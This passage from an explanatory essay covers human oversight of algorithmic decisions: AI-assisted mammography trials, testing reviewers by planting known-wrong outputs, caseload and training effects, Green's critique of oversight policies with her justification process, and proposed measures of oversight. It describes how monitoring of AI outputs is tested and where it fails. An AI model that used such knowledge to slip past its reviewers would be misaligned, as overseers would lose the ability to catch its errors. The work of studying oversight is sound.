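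The trial also can't show how much the radiologists added, because it had no group in which the AI decided alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, that also tested AI alone. One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. So the radiologist working with AI added fairly little to finding cancers, though a radiologist may contribute more by dismissing false alarms.

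In a study in Korea, where only one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women. According to the review, the Swedish, Korean and ScreenTrustCAD results should not be averaged, because each study divided the work differently. Detection was also higher with AI in routine screening in Denmark (8.2 per 1,000, up from 7.0) and Germany (6.7, compared with 5.7). These programmes didn't assign women at random, so other differences may explain part of the improvement.

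A hospital that copies the Swedish rule may not get the same results if it uses different software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version from the Swedish trial gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, while a newer version gave it to 93.5%. So an update can change which women get a second reader, even if the rule stays the same. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, the ones that screening most needed to catch. Under the Swedish rule, just one radiologist would have read the images of the other 55%.

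### Testing the reviewers

An agency can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting outputs it knows are wrong, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. Airports routinely do something similar with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, then shows screeners whether they spotted the weapons. The agency has to make sure that a planted error never takes effect, even if a reviewer approves it.

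Suppose each caseworker reviews 60 files a day, and the agency plants one wrong fraud score among them. In a five-day week, 20 caseworkers will see 100 planted errors. If they catch 60, the office's true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Measuring one caseworker's catch rate as precisely would take 100 working days, so the method is better for assessing an office than for ranking its staff.

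The false override rate is harder to measure, because it is usually much lower. If caseworkers override 8 of 400 outputs that the agency knows to be correct, the rate is 2%, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from 1% to 4%. When an AI is right 95% of the time, reviewers improve accuracy only if their catch rate is more than 19 times their false override rate. A catch rate of 60% is 30 times as high as 2% but only 15 times as high as 4%, so the agency wouldn't know whether its reviewers improve accuracy.

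Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If they are too obvious, the agency will overestimate its catch rate. Planting many errors can also change how people review. Suppose 1,000 files contain 10 real errors, so the odds of an output being right are 99 to 1. Adding 20 planted errors lowers the odds to 33 to 1. Having more errors to find may keep reviewers alert, but it also gives them reason to override on weaker evidence, so they may reject more correct outputs.

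Planted errors could also serve as training if reviewers learn afterwards what they missed. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a system's errors during training became better at spotting them later. General teaching about AI seems less promising, since physicians trained in AI literacy still followed bad advice. Older research found that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it.

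The main argument for limiting caseloads is that reviewers can't catch errors in files they have no time to check. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as one factor that undermines oversight, but they did not test how much a lower caseload would help. An agency could test this by randomly assigning half its caseworkers 30 files a day instead of 60, planting the same errors in both groups' files, and comparing how many each group catches.

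Sterz and colleagues also warn that reviewers may avoid justified overrides if they must report each one. The software in Polish job centres created this problem because clerks had to give reasons only when they disagreed with its output. An agency could instead require reasons for a random sample of all decisions, and promise not to punish people for well-reasoned overrides that turn out to be wrong. This proposal is sensible, but Sterz and colleagues do not test it.

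Giving someone the job of oversight can create new problems. An HR manager who has to hire the strongest candidates and also prevent unfairness may neglect fairness when the two conflict. Adding a second overseer doesn't necessarily solve this. In a hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found that two official overseers might each leave the job to the other. Overseers may also get bored, so *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about designing oversight, recommends giving them stimulating tasks and some autonomy. Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed jobs sometimes override outputs just to feel needed, which would raise the false override rate.

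### Should agencies have to prove that oversight works?

Better training and smaller caseloads don't settle whether an agency should use an algorithm at all. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that policymakers often use human oversight to avoid this question. Of the 41 policies surveyed, 20 restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement.

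The first of Green's two objections to these policies is that most of the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies ask of them. People often follow an algorithm's wrong advice, and when they override the algorithm, they tend to make its decisions worse.

The promise of oversight also makes flawed algorithms seem safe and shifts the blame to frontline staff. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the people using it, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they hadn't chosen to use such an unreliable system.

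Green also finds a contradiction in a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling. The court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But if a score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the judge's discretion may not remove the errors and biases that worried the court.

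Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it, in the following steps:

1. It rules out uses that would violate people's rights however accurate the algorithm was.
2. It considers how much individual judgment the decision requires and whether tests show the algorithm to be accurate and fair.
3. It tests whether people can oversee the algorithm, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it.
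4. It publishes the evidence, along with a plan for monitoring the reviewers after launch, and waits for approval from the public or an elected body.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the city council approves it. The most important change is that the agency would have to assume oversight doesn't work until it has evidence that it does.

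This process would be slow and expensive, but it could still prevent more errors than it causes. Suppose an agency decides 5,000 claims a month and the process takes six months. If the new system would raise accuracy by 4 percentage points, the delay causes 1,200 wrong decisions. If the system would lower accuracy by 4 points and the agency would take two years to notice, the process prevents 4,800. Leaving aside the cost of the tests, the process reduces errors on average if the chance of a bad system is above 20%. Two years is plausible, since Michigan let software decide fraud cases alone for almost that long before it stopped. For a small agency with a low-risk system, though, the full process could cost more than it saves. Green would require it only for high-stakes uses, and agencies that buy the same system could share the cost of testing it.

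Another objection is that Green's proposal holds algorithms to a stricter standard than people. Agencies don't have to prove that their caseworkers decide well without software, and if those caseworkers are often wrong, rejecting a helpful algorithm also harms claimants. Green answers that an agency can reject an algorithm and still improve its decisions in other ways.

Laboratory tests could also be misleading, because participants can't phone a claimant or go a year without practising the decisions themselves. A randomised pilot like the one with social workers in Colorado is more realistic, but it means using the algorithm on real families before anyone knows whether it helps. This seems acceptable if the pilot is small, staff keep the final decision and somebody is ready to stop it.

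Sterz and colleagues read the evidence more hopefully than Green, citing studies in which people did catch automated errors. The Colorado and Swedish trials, both published after Green's article, add to the case that people and AI can work well together. They don't undermine Green's proposal, since both tested people and software together, as Green wants agencies to do. They also leave unanswered the second objection, Green's argument that if a use of facial recognition is unjust, a reviewer who catches the software's mistakes only makes that use harder to oppose.

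### How to tell whether a change has worked

An agency that has to provide evidence needs to know what to measure. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, report on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, where one group discussed this. It proposed measures for each part of an oversight system:

- For the AI, how well it performs with and without oversight.
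- For the reviewers, their knowledge, motivation, efficiency and mental workload.
- For the tools that support them, how well these detect problems and how easy they are to interpret.
- For interventions, how long it takes to resolve a problem and whether people follow the agreed procedure.
- For the organisation, its documentation, its costs and its overall results.

Performance with and without oversight is the most important of these, because it measures the difference reviewers make. The others can help explain a disappointing result. If caseworkers understand the system and want to catch errors but still miss most of them, the agency might look at their workload before it pays for more training.

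The group also recommended comparing different designs and combining figures with interviews. For example, an agency could have some caseworkers judge each claim before seeing its score and show others the score immediately, then compare their catch rates, false override rates and time per file. Interviews might reveal that people in the first group had started entering random answers to see the score sooner, which wouldn't be clear from the catch rate alone.

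Another seminar group, which discussed the law, concluded that deciding how much oversight is enough takes a value judgment. A test may show that smaller caseloads raise the catch rate from 40% to 60%, but the agency must still judge whether wrongly accusing the remaining 40% is acceptable. It should decide this before running the test, so that it can't lower the standard to fit the result.
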